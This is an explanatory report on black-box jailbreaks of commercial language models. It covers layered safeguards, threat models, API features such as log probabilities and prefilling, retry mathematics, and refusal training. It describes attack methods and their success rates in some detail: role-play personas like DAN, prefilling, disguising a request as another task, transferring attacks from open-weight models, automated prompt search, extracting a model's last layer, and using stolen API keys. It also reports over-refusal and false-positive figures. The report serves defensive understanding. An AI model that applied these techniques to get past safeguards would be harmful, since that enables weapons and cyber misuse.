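# Black-box jailbreak attacks on commercial language models: what access an attacker needs and why such attacks are hard to prevent

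## What a black-box jailbreak is

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. The model stores these patterns in its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Most people who use a commercial model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude never have access to its weights. The company keeps them on its own computers and sells a hosted service that lets customers send prompts through a website or from a program and get answers back.

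Language models can give help that their providers want them to withhold. For example, a model that can help a vaccine researcher with biology can also provide information that would help someone build a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards and obtain such help. A black-box jailbreak uses only the prompts the attacker sends and the responses the model returns.

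Definitions of a jailbreak vary slightly. Anthropic counts any unusual prompting that bypasses a model's safeguards, of whatever kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 flagship model, counts only prompts that defeat the model's own training to refuse. The difference matters when reading test results, because OpenAI runs the tests for its narrower definition with the surrounding safeguards switched off, while an outside attacker has to beat the whole system.

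Providers care most about biological, chemical and cyber misuse because it could cause severe harm on a large scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites easier development of weapons of mass destruction and sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure as the concerns in its report *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

### One harmful request, layer by layer

Suppose someone opens an account and asks for help improving a method for growing a dangerous toxin. OpenAI lists roughly this kind of help as restricted. Commercial systems differ in detail, but they usually handle such a request roughly as follows.

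A provider can first control access through accounts, by verifying who its customers are and keeping some capabilities for people it has vetted. OpenAI runs one vetted-access programme for life-science organisations and another for cybersecurity defenders. Someone outside the life-science programme gets the ordinary restrictions, and if their account's earlier behaviour has marked it as risky, OpenAI can make the model refuse a wider range of requests.

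A safety classifier then checks the prompt. This is a separate and usually smaller automated system that judges prompts or answers and can block them. OpenAI uses two tiers. A fast classifier decides only whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model works out what kind of threat it represents, if any, and can block the response. The toxin question should trigger the first tier on its topic alone. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is called a fallback.

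If the prompt gets through, the model itself may decline, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This training works well on plainly harmful ones. On OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to severe requests and 0.970 on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

If the model starts to answer anyway, a classifier can examine the answer, since an innocent-looking prompt may still produce a plainly harmful reply. In higher-risk settings, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If it detects a suspicious pattern, it pauses the text being sent to the user while another check determines whether the content is harmful. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the model begins writing while a separate system inspects the prompt. The service holds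 back all of the text until the inspection ends, so the attacker never sees a partial answer.

Even if all of this fails and the attacker gets the information, the provider still has a stored log. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks afterward, and it conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the policy has real downsides with customers. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same trade-off, saying that old records reveal patterns that live checks miss, but that many users would prefer that nobody kept them.

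The log is useful for later review. OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in some cases, human review, after which it may restrict, suspend or ban them. This can't take back the answer about the toxin, but it can stop the next one, and OpenAI's defence against biological misuse relies on that. The company's working hypothesis is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about one response getting past one layer. That seems reasonable for laboratory work, but it would be less reassuring wherever a single answer is enough to do damage.

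Engineers call this stacking of imperfect safeguards defence in depth. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. If they do, a disguised request with a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers gets past all three one time in a thousand. If the same disguises fool every layer, it gets past all three one time in ten. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less correlated.

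### What the attacker can see

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target. The usual labels appear in a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the system. For a language model, this includes the weights, which the attacker can use to compute gradients, or how a small change to the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, has white-box access to it.

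An attacker with black-box access can submit prompts and read the system's responses but cannot see its weights, internal states or classifier scores. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use.

Grey-box access is anything in between, and it typically provides some partial signal, such as a score. OpenAI gave outside testers of Astra grey-box access through a special interface that reported blocking decisions at different stages of the safeguards. A member of the public who gets a refusal often cannot tell which layer produced it.

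Authors draw the line between black-box and grey-box access differently. NIST's account of query access includes services that return the model's confidence along with its answer. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, allow a black-box attacker to see only the output text, and Yin and colleagues specify that the internals of the safety classifier are hidden too. The stricter definition is closer to the access that a commercial chatbot user has.

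### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection, as most people now use the term, the hostile text comes from somebody else. For example, an office worker might ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page where a stranger has planted an instruction to send the worker's files to an outside address. The worker is the victim of this attack. NIST traces the weakness to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a model can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

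Sources use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. Luo and Han follow OWASP, a software-security foundation, in treating jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. NIST and OpenAI both use "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the application developer's instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking, and "indirect" prompt injection for cases where an attacker plants instructions in a web page. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes widely on AI, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking".

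Confusing jailbreaks with prompt injection causes practical problems, because some defences against one work poorly against the other. Banning the account helps a lot against a persistent jailbreaker but does nothing against a poisoned web page, where the account holder is innocent. Test scores don't carry over either. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attacks in one internal evaluation, but this doesn't show how well the model resists a user who wants the harmful answer.

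Providers place some rule-breaking outside both categories. Anthropic, for instance, does not consider it a cybersecurity risk when someone gets Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), and it publishes those prompts itself.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks, and, as OpenAI puts it, needs no redesign for each new request. A technique that obtains real help with 90 out of 100 such requests would be universal, while one that works on only three would be narrow. There is no agreed cut-off between the two.

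Breadth matters because serious harm tends to take many steps. An attacker whose project raises twenty forbidden questions can use one universal jailbreak for all of them, whereas an attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to search for another at the second question. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that the universal jailbreaks its testers found extract answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Some defences could in principle make a jailbroken model's answers muddled, but that did not happen in those tests.

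Anthropic also describes a milder case, the minor jailbreak. As a safety margin, providers often block some requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer some of these requests, but not dangerous ones.

People can disagree about how to classify a particular finding. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers could prompt it into identifying software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone but objected that a "narrow, non-universal" jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial product. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing the model with weaker ones provides the right kind of evidence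 because it measures what the attacker gained.

A narrow jailbreak can still be harmful. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives a technique that works on a single vulnerability zero for breadth, but assessors can raise the overall rating if that one output is, for example, a new critical flaw in widely used software.

### Success rates and false positives

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack obtains the withheld help. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester tries 100 harmful requests five times each, and 50 of the 500 attempts succeed. The per-attempt rate is 10%. The per-request rate is 50% if 50 different requests each succeeded once, but 10% if ten requests succeeded all five times. The per-request rate matters more to an attacker who can retry and needs only one good answer.

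Retrying works because models choose their words with some randomness, so a model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on another. Luo and Han measured this with 100 plainly worded harmful requests and no jailbreak, counting a request as a success if any try got through. Their results for three older models follow.

| Tries per request | Vicuna | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
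| 5 | 58% | 7% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 8% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 11% | 9% |

Vicuna, a weakly defended open-weight model, blocks some attacks at first but almost none once the attacker simply keeps trying. The two commercial models hold up much better, though attacks on them also succeed slightly more often with repeated tries. A success rate published without the number of tries is therefore hard to interpret. The rate also depends on who or what decides that an answer was harmful, and Luo and Han note that automated judges still mistake harmless answers for harmful ones and vice versa.

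A false positive is a harmless request that the system flags or blocks. If a service receives 10,000 harmless requests and blocks 200, its false positive rate is 2%. Even at this low rate, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would block 200,000 of them.

Safeguards that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more benign ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's Astra with its safeguards in place and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and 4.7% of benign ones. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 66.2% and 1%. Not all of the 17.1% that Astra did not refuse are dangerous, since SecureBio had observed with the earlier model that such answers vary widely in risk.

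### From user tricks to a tested property

In 2022 and 2023 jailbreaking mostly meant users trading clever prompts, many of which told the chatbot to play a character without rules. The best known was "Do Anything Now", or DAN. Such prompts now work poorly. When Luo and Han tried DAN and two similar personas on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, each succeeded on at most one request in 100, a lower rate than asking directly. Researchers had meanwhile automated the search for jailbreaks. A 2023 paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used gradients to find strings of text that got models to comply with many different requests they would otherwise refuse. Willison (2026) points to Anthropic's later classifiers as a relevant response to that class of attack. By 2025 government testers were measuring jailbreak resistance in hours. AISI found universal jailbreaks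 in every system it tested, but one took 10 minutes of expert time and another, against a system released six months later, took more than seven hours. For Astra in 2026, OpenAI brought in four private red-teaming organisations, firms that attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, although the company's own searches, which had privileged access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, did find new ones.

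## Working out what an attacker can send, see and spend

OpenAI's staff had more access than the outside testers, which probably helps explain why they found new jailbreaks in Astra when the testers found no serious ones. A claim that a model resists jailbreaks therefore means little without a description of what the attacker had to work with. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It includes what the attacker wants, what they can send, see and spend, and which kinds of attack are excluded.

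### Writing the threat model

Yin and colleagues wrote a compact threat model for testing their own defence. The attacker has black-box access to a hosted model with a filter in front of it, and looks for the prompt Q that gives the highest value of

Pr[DEF(Q) = Pass and JUDGE(R) = True].

Here DEF(Q) is the filter's decision on the prompt, R is the model's response, and JUDGE(R) is a verdict on whether that response is harmful. The expression is a probability because the model's answers vary between tries.

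An attack succeeds only if the same prompt gets past the filter and draws a harmful answer from the model, which helps the defender. Suppose a heavy disguise passes the filter 90% of the time but obscures the request so much that only 10% of the prompts that get through produce harmful answers. That attack succeeds 9% of the time. A lighter disguise that passes the filter 40% of the time and then produces a harmful answer in half of those cases succeeds 20% of the time, so it works better for the attacker even though the filter catches it more often.

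Yin and colleagues leave out attacks that use images, corrupted training data or prompt injection. Their formula has no budget, so it describes the best possible prompt, whether or not anyone could find it. Luo and Han add a budget by capping the number of queries for each family of attack, since queries cost money and risk detection. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) count tokens and time separately in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Providers charge for tokens, which are the words and fragments of words that models read and write, and they limit how many requests a customer can make in a given period. A faster attack can cost more money than a slower one.

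A usable threat model for the toxin request in the previous section might describe an attacker who wants accurate answers to most of twenty restricted questions. They have one paid developer account and can send text but no images. They see released answers and block notices. They can spend $1,000 and two weeks, they know enough biology to spot a wrong answer, and nobody inside the company is helping them. A provider that tests its system against this attacker learns how well the system resists that person, but much less about how it would resist someone with fifty accounts or someone who can retrain the model.

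### What each kind of customer controls

Providers sell several levels of access. A chat user types into a website or an app. A developer connects their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). A fine-tuning customer also supplies examples, which the provider uses to train a private version of the model. Fine-tuning goes beyond black-box access because the customer can change the weights, but not see them.

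The table below combines information from several 2026 documentation pages, chiefly OpenAI's *Create chat completion* and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

| | Chat user | Developer | Fine-tuning customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Types messages, attaches files | Sends the whole conversation by program, including the model's earlier turns | As a developer, plus training examples |
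| System prompt | The provider writes it | The developer writes it | The customer writes it |
| Opening words of the answer | No control | Some older Claude models only | Depends on the base model |
| Token probabilities | Not visible | Some OpenAI models, up to 20 candidates per position | Depends on the base model |
| Retries | Edits or resends by hand | By program; OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 answers to one prompt | As a developer |
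| Block notices | On Claude, a notice and the name of the model that answered instead | On Claude, a policy category and a short explanation | Depends on the provider |

The options also vary by model. OpenAI warns that its newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may not support all of them.

A developer can use the system prompt to tell the model, for example, that it is serving a hospital pharmacy. The model should then answer questions about drug doses that it might treat cautiously elsewhere. The provider usually has no way to check that the pharmacy exists.

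### Features that providers have restricted

Several of the developer options in the table have shrunk since 2024. The clearest case where security was the reason is token probabilities.

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, and some let the developer add a bias that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. When a model refuses a request, the returned probabilities can show an attacker how close it came to saying something else, which the text of the refusal doesn't show.

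Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can use these options to recover part of the model. A model's last layer takes an internal summary of h numbers and multiplies it by a large matrix to produce one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the summary. In the smallest LLaMA model, for instance, all 32,000 logits depend on only 4,096 numbers. If an attacker collects the full list of logits for many different prompts, the first h lists can all be independent, but every list after that is a combination of earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives h, the model's width. The same lists yield the matrix, up to a linear transformation that the attacker can't determine.

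The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned full lists of logits, so they reconstructed them from the few log probabilities available and the logit bias option. They extracted the whole last-layer matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They found the exact width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost under $2,000. OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand, and both OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

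One layer is a small part of a model, and knowing it doesn't let an attacker compute gradients through the rest. Carlini and colleagues say only that it makes the model slightly less of a black box. The more useful finding for defenders is that an option providers added for ordinary customers revealed something they were trying to keep secret.

OpenAI still documents both the bias option and log probabilities, but many of its current models reject requests for log probabilities. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support them, though GPT-5.1 still returned some. A participant in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, dates the change to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and guesses that the company wanted to hide information. This guess would fit OpenAI's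 response to Carlini and colleagues, but the error message includes no reason for the restriction.

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Willison, in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, quotes Anthropic's May 2025 safety document for Claude Opus 4, which reported that prompting the model as if it had already begun a harmful answer sometimes worked. Prefilling was available to developers through the API but not to users of the chat website. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, prefilling was removed with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Fable 5 rejects it too. The notes give no reason. Security is a plausible reason, given the earlier finding, but Anthropic may also have wanted to simplify the interface.

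The same release notes record other restrictions. Since Claude Opus 4.7, several models have returned an error if a developer changes the settings that control how random the answers are. Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning, only a summary if the developer asks for one. From Fable 5.1 onward, for accounts opened since the end of August 2026, the API also rejects a request that sends the model's reasoning back to it if the developer has altered the earlier conversation. Anthropic explains one related rule, saying it blocks requests that try to extract the model's reasoning because its terms forbid reverse engineering and copying. This protects the company from competitors, but it also keeps attackers from seeing the model's reasoning about their request.

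OpenAI is phasing out self-service fine-tuning, on a timetable given in its *Deprecations* page. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and in January 2027 it will stop accepting new training jobs from anyone. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. The change removes a risky kind of access, since further training can weaken a model's refusals. But Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI coding, attributes the decision to newer models needing less fine-tuning, so OpenAI seems to have made it for commercial reasons.

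### What a refusal gives away

An attacker with none of these extras still learns something from each failure. When a safety classifier blocks a request to a current Claude model, Anthropic tells the developer which policy area triggered the block. There are five named categories, including "cyber" and "bio", and an unnamed one. Counting a request that goes through, each try has seven possible outcomes and reveals at most about 2.8 bits of information. This is far less than a list of probabilities would reveal, but it adds up over many tries. Even ten yes-or-no replies can in principle distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

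An attacker can also learn from the timing of a block. If it arrives partway through an answer, rather than before the model has written anything, the prompt itself got through. According to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the category also distinguishes a classifier's block from the model's own decision to decline. A developer on Claude can therefore sometimes identify the layer that stopped them, while a chat user often can't.

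A written refusal gives the user more information than a category label does. If a model replies that it can't help with increasing a toxin's yield but can explain how the toxin affects the body, the user learns which part of the request it refused and roughly where the limit is. Most people who receive that reply have an ordinary question and benefit from the explanation.

Feedback from blocks is also noisy. Anthropic says its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so something the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic also tells users who want to return to Fable after a fallback that editing the earlier message often helps. This is sensible advice for a chemistry teacher whose harmless question looked suspicious, but Anthropic can't give it to the teacher without also giving it to attackers.

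A provider could avoid giving attackers feedback by weakening the answer without saying so. Honest users then can't tell whether an answer is poor because the question was hard or because the provider held something back, and they have no reason to report a false positive they don't know about. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, drew attention to a passage in Fable 5's safety document about invisibly limiting the model's effectiveness on requests to help develop rival AI models. By autumn, Anthropic's documentation listed the same area as an ordinary, visible block.

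### Many cheap attempts

A failed attempt usually costs almost nothing. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped charging for requests that it blocked before the model wrote anything, which was fair to customers with harmless questions. By September it had resumed charging for them in three categories, including biology, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose categories where it had measured few false positives, and blocked cybersecurity requests remained free.

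Charging for blocked requests mainly deters attackers who need very long prompts. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a thousand blocked biology prompts of 412 tokens each, the length of the sample request in Anthropic's documentation, would cost $4.12. A thousand prompts of 100,000 tokens each would cost $1,000. Every blocked request also counts towards the customer's rate limit, which may be a greater obstacle for an attacker in a hurry.

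If attempts are cheap, an attacker can repeat an attack that rarely works enough times that it will probably succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%.

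| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is useful, but it doesn't stop an attacker whose program can make them overnight.

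Real attempts are not independent, however. When Luo and Han tested repeated plain requests, the success rate against GPT-4o rose only from 7% after five tries to 11% after 80. It would have reached about 69% if every request had the same chance of success on every try. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 5% to 9%, while the formula predicts 56%.

The likely explanation is that some requests are much more likely to get an answer than others. Suppose 100 requests have an average success rate of 1% per try. If each has a 1% chance, 100 tries at each will get answers to about 63 of them. If the model always answers one request and never answers the other 99, the average is still 1%, but repetition will never get answers to more than one. When chances are unequal, repeating the same prompts does no better than the formula predicts from the average, and often much worse.

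Attackers rarely repeat the same prompt, though. They change it based on the responses they get, which can raise their chance of success as they go. One success may also make the next much easier if the jailbreak is universal. But the provider may ban the account or fix the weakness partway through, which lowers the chance. The formula is best used to see how quickly small chances add up, since it could overestimate or underestimate a particular attacker's chance of success.

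### More prompts than anyone can list

There are far too many prompts that work to find and block them all. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, according to Carlini and colleagues, so there are 10^100 possible sequences of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the readable ones are still too numerous to test, and current Claude models accept up to a million tokens at a time.

Judging prompts by their meaning helps a defender by reducing countless wordings to a few cases, but models also respond to style. Willison describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on attacks that work because a model mistakes outside text for its own reasoning. When the researchers rewrote the text in a different style but kept its meaning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A defender who tested only the rewritten version would have badly underestimated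 the risk.

The opposite difficulty is that harmless and harmful requests can overlap. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, the model refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code. The researchers then did further work by hand to turn its fixes into test scripts. Blocking the request for fixes would mean refusing to fix bugs. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the government's report, argued that the model was working as intended because defenders need this kind of help.

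According to Yin and colleagues, a classifier trained on examples of known attacks can do well on similar ones but falls behind when new attacks appear. Its developers can compensate by widening what it blocks, but this usually produces more false positives.

### Borrowed and automated attacks

An attacker can first develop an attack on an open-weight model, where they can compute gradients and nobody monitors their attempts, and then try it on a commercial model. Researchers call this transfer. It probably works because models are trained on much of the same text and similar examples of refusals, so they share some weaknesses.

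Attackers can also automate the search with another AI system. Typically one model writes candidate prompts, another scores the replies, and a program keeps the promising candidates. This lets people with little skill in writing jailbreaks use computing power instead.

Luo and Han tested both approaches and prewritten templates on the same 100 harmful requests. The table compares the best result of each kind with that of asking plainly the same number of times, again as per-request rates.

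| Kind of attack | Attempts per request | GPT-4o: plain | GPT-4o: best attack | Claude Sonnet 4: plain | Claude Sonnet 4: best attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transferred from open-weight models | 15 | 7% | 16% | 5% | 44% |
| Templates that constrain the style of the answer | 5 | 7% | 38% | 5% | 8% |
| Templates that disguise the request as another task | 36 | 8% | 98% | 6% | 60% |
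| Prompts written by another model | 80 | 11% | 87% | 9% | 17% |

Transferred attacks worked well on weaker models. All five succeeded on at least 74% of requests to GPT-3.5. On Claude Sonnet 4, four of the five did no better than asking plainly, but the fifth succeeded on 44% of requests. A provider that tested only the first four would have concluded that transfer was not a concern.

Automated methods were similarly uneven. The four tested succeeded on between 34% and 87% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 11% for plain repetition. On Claude Sonnet 4, two of them beat plain repetition, at 12% and 17%, and two did worse, at 3% and 1%. Automated attacks are therefore not necessarily strong, and the simple disguises did better than all four on both models with fewer than half as many attempts.

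These results come from an earlier generation of models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, and the tests cover only single prompts, with the models' reasoning switched off. Picking the best attack of each kind afterwards also slightly overstates the attacker's success, although a real attacker would try several too. But the four automated methods date from 2023 and 2024, and attackers now have much more capable models to write their prompts. Automated attacks have probably improved since, but these figures don't measure whether they have improved faster than the defences.

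### Accounts and stolen keys

All of this requires an account. Providers want customers, so signing up for ordinary access usually takes little more than contact details and a means of payment. If the provider bans an account, the attacker can try to open another.

Attackers can also use somebody else's account. Developers identify themselves to an API with a key, a long string of characters that works like a password. Programmers sometimes leave keys in published code by mistake, and anyone who finds one can send requests in the owner's name. The owner pays for those requests, including blocked prompts, so the charge doesn't deter the attacker. Any ban also falls on the owner.

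In 2026 Anthropic introduced three measures that limit how long a stolen credential stays useful. In May it let organisations replace permanent keys with short-lived tokens from their own login systems, in July it added expiry dates for keys, and in August it introduced keys that stop working when their owner leaves the organisation. All three are optional, so a developer can still create a key that never expires.

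An app built on a model, such as a homework app, may send thousands of people's requests through one developer's account, and any of those people could be attempting a jailbreak. OpenAI lets the developer attach an identifier to each request, preferably a scrambled version of the username, so that OpenAI can tell the app's users apart. This relies on the developer being honest, because an attacker who is the developer can make up as many identifiers as they like.

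### Money, expertise and patience

Attackers differ in which of these resources they have, and each safeguard affects some of them more than others.

A well-funded attacker can pay for long prompts, many accounts and the computing power for an automated search. Charging for blocked requests barely deters them. Identity checks are a bigger obstacle, because a convincing identity as a vetted laboratory is harder to buy than tokens.

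Two kinds of expertise help an attacker. Skill at jailbreaking helps them invent a new kind of attack when the known ones stop working, and AISI measured how long experts with this skill took. Knowledge of the subject helps them recognise a good answer. An attacker who knows no biology has an unreliable JUDGE, in the notation of Yin and colleagues, and may stop at a confident but wrong answer or discard a right one. A jailbreak that obtains accurate help is therefore less useful to a novice than its success rate suggests, unless the novice can check the answers some other way.

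Patient attackers can work slowly enough to stay under rate limits, and can retry old techniques whenever a provider releases a new model. They gain the least from token probabilities and other rich feedback because they have time to learn slowly, so removing those features would mostly slow down skilled attackers who are short of time. The main threat to a patient attacker is a provider that connects requests made weeks apart.

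The most worrying attackers would have all three resources, but a well-funded team with its own scientists may need the model's help less. A jailbreak could most help people who know enough to use a good answer but not enough to work it out themselves. That depends on the task, and a threat model should specify which of these attackers it covers.

### What a provider can withhold

A provider has to let customers send text and receive text back, because that is the service it sells. It can withhold nearly everything else in the table of access levels, but removing any of it also affects customers who mean no harm.

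Developers used log probabilities to estimate how confident a model was. A program that sorts insurance claims might use them to send uncertain cases to a person. One developer in the forum thread about GPT-5 had to remove log probabilities after switching models and asked for another way to score confidence. A developer can prompt the model for a confidence estimate in words, but that is a different measurement, and the developer would have to test how reliable it was.

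Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for ordinary purposes such as skipping introductions, keeping a fictional character consistent, and forcing the answer into a format that a program could read. Anthropic finished testing a dedicated feature for fixed formats a week before it removed prefilling from Opus 4.6, so developers who needed only a fixed format had a replacement. For the other uses, developers now have to rely on instructions in the prompt, which the model may not follow.

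Less informative block notices would hurt more people. A developer needs the category to decide whether to send the request to another model, and a researcher needs it to report a mistake. Anthropic's automatic fallback also depends on it, because the company recommends different models for different categories and none for some. Removing the category would deny the attacker less than three bits of information per attempt, which seems too small a benefit for a provider that still has many false positives. Without fine-tuning, customers would lose one way to teach a model an industry's terms and style, though they can now do more of this with instructions.

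A provider can restrict a feature or capability to vetted users instead of removing it for everyone. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two levels of access for approved cybersecurity defenders, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red above it. Anthropic runs a verification programme for people whose legitimate defensive work is blocked by the safeguards on its Opus models. Such programmes let a provider be stricter with the public while still serving the professionals who need the help most. They work less well for independent researchers and students, who may have good reasons but no institution to vouch for them. They also give attackers more reason to steal approved accounts.

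## Training the model to refuse

A model that has only learned to continue text will often answer the toxin question, because answers usually follow questions in the text it learned from. Developers train it to refuse later, in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Examples and preferences

The simplest method is to train the model on examples of good responses. People or another model write answers, mostly polite refusals, to a large number of harmful requests, and the developer trains the model to make those answers more likely. The model quickly learns the form of a refusal. It learns less about how to distinguish a toxicology student's question from a weapon-maker's, because each example contains one good answer and no information about how bad the alternatives are.

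Preference training adds comparisons. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a second system that gives each answer a score r such that

Pr[A preferred to B] = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If a refusal scores two points more than a recipe for the toxin, the reward model predicts that raters would prefer the refusal 88% of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. The penalty keeps the model from producing strange text that the reward model overrates, but it also preserves some of the old tendency to answer.

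Human raters are slow and expensive, so in 2022 Anthropic had a model judge which answers were less harmful, using a written list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution but gives few details of the method. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports no meaningful change in the training summary for the next version. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a similar approach, in which the score comes partly from a reward model and partly from another model that grades answers against set criteria.

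### Reasoning about a written policy

Models that reason before answering can also learn the safety rules directly. OpenAI described one method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. The developer gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant part of the safety policy, and asks it to work out which rules apply before it answers. A grading model that can also see the policy scores the reasoning and answers. The developer keeps those that score well and trains the model on them with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to recall the rules unaided. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores new answers against the policy.

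Asked the toxin question, a model trained this way might reason that the user wants a higher yield, that the policy restricts this however the user phrases it, and that explaining how the toxin affects the body is allowed. This training should generalise better than memorised refusals, because the rule still applies when an attacker finds a new way to disguise the request. OpenAI gives much the same reason for training GPT-6 Astra to reason about its policies.

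A model can still apply its policy correctly to false information. If the policy allows more detail for a hospital pharmacy, an attacker may get that detail by falsely claiming to be one. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, a model from earlier in 2026, to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify.

### Training on known attacks

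Developers also collect jailbreaks that worked and train the model to respond to them properly. Human testers can't produce enough of these, so OpenAI uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to generate them.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates the improvement, because attacker models wrote the fixed set of test prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models.

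Testing the model against attackers it never trained against is more informative. Half the prompts in that fixed set came from such an attacker, and OpenAI reports high refusal rates on the set as a whole. OpenAI also ran attackers that hold a conversation and adjust to the model's replies, and that were quite different from the ones used in training. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too. This is fairly strong evidence that the training teaches the model more than a list of known tricks. But OpenAI built both the attackers and the defence, and someone outside the company may think of something that none of these attackers tried.

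### Safe partial answers

All of these methods can produce a model that either helps or refuses, which is a poor fit for dual-use questions. OpenAI introduced a method called safe completions with GPT-5 in 2025. It grades the model's answer instead of classifying the user's request. The reward is roughly helpfulness multiplied by safety, each between 0 and 1.

Suppose the model considers three answers to the toxin question. A full protocol might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how the toxin works and how doctors treat exposure might score 0.5 and 1, for a reward of 0.5. The model learns to give the explanation. Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of zero.

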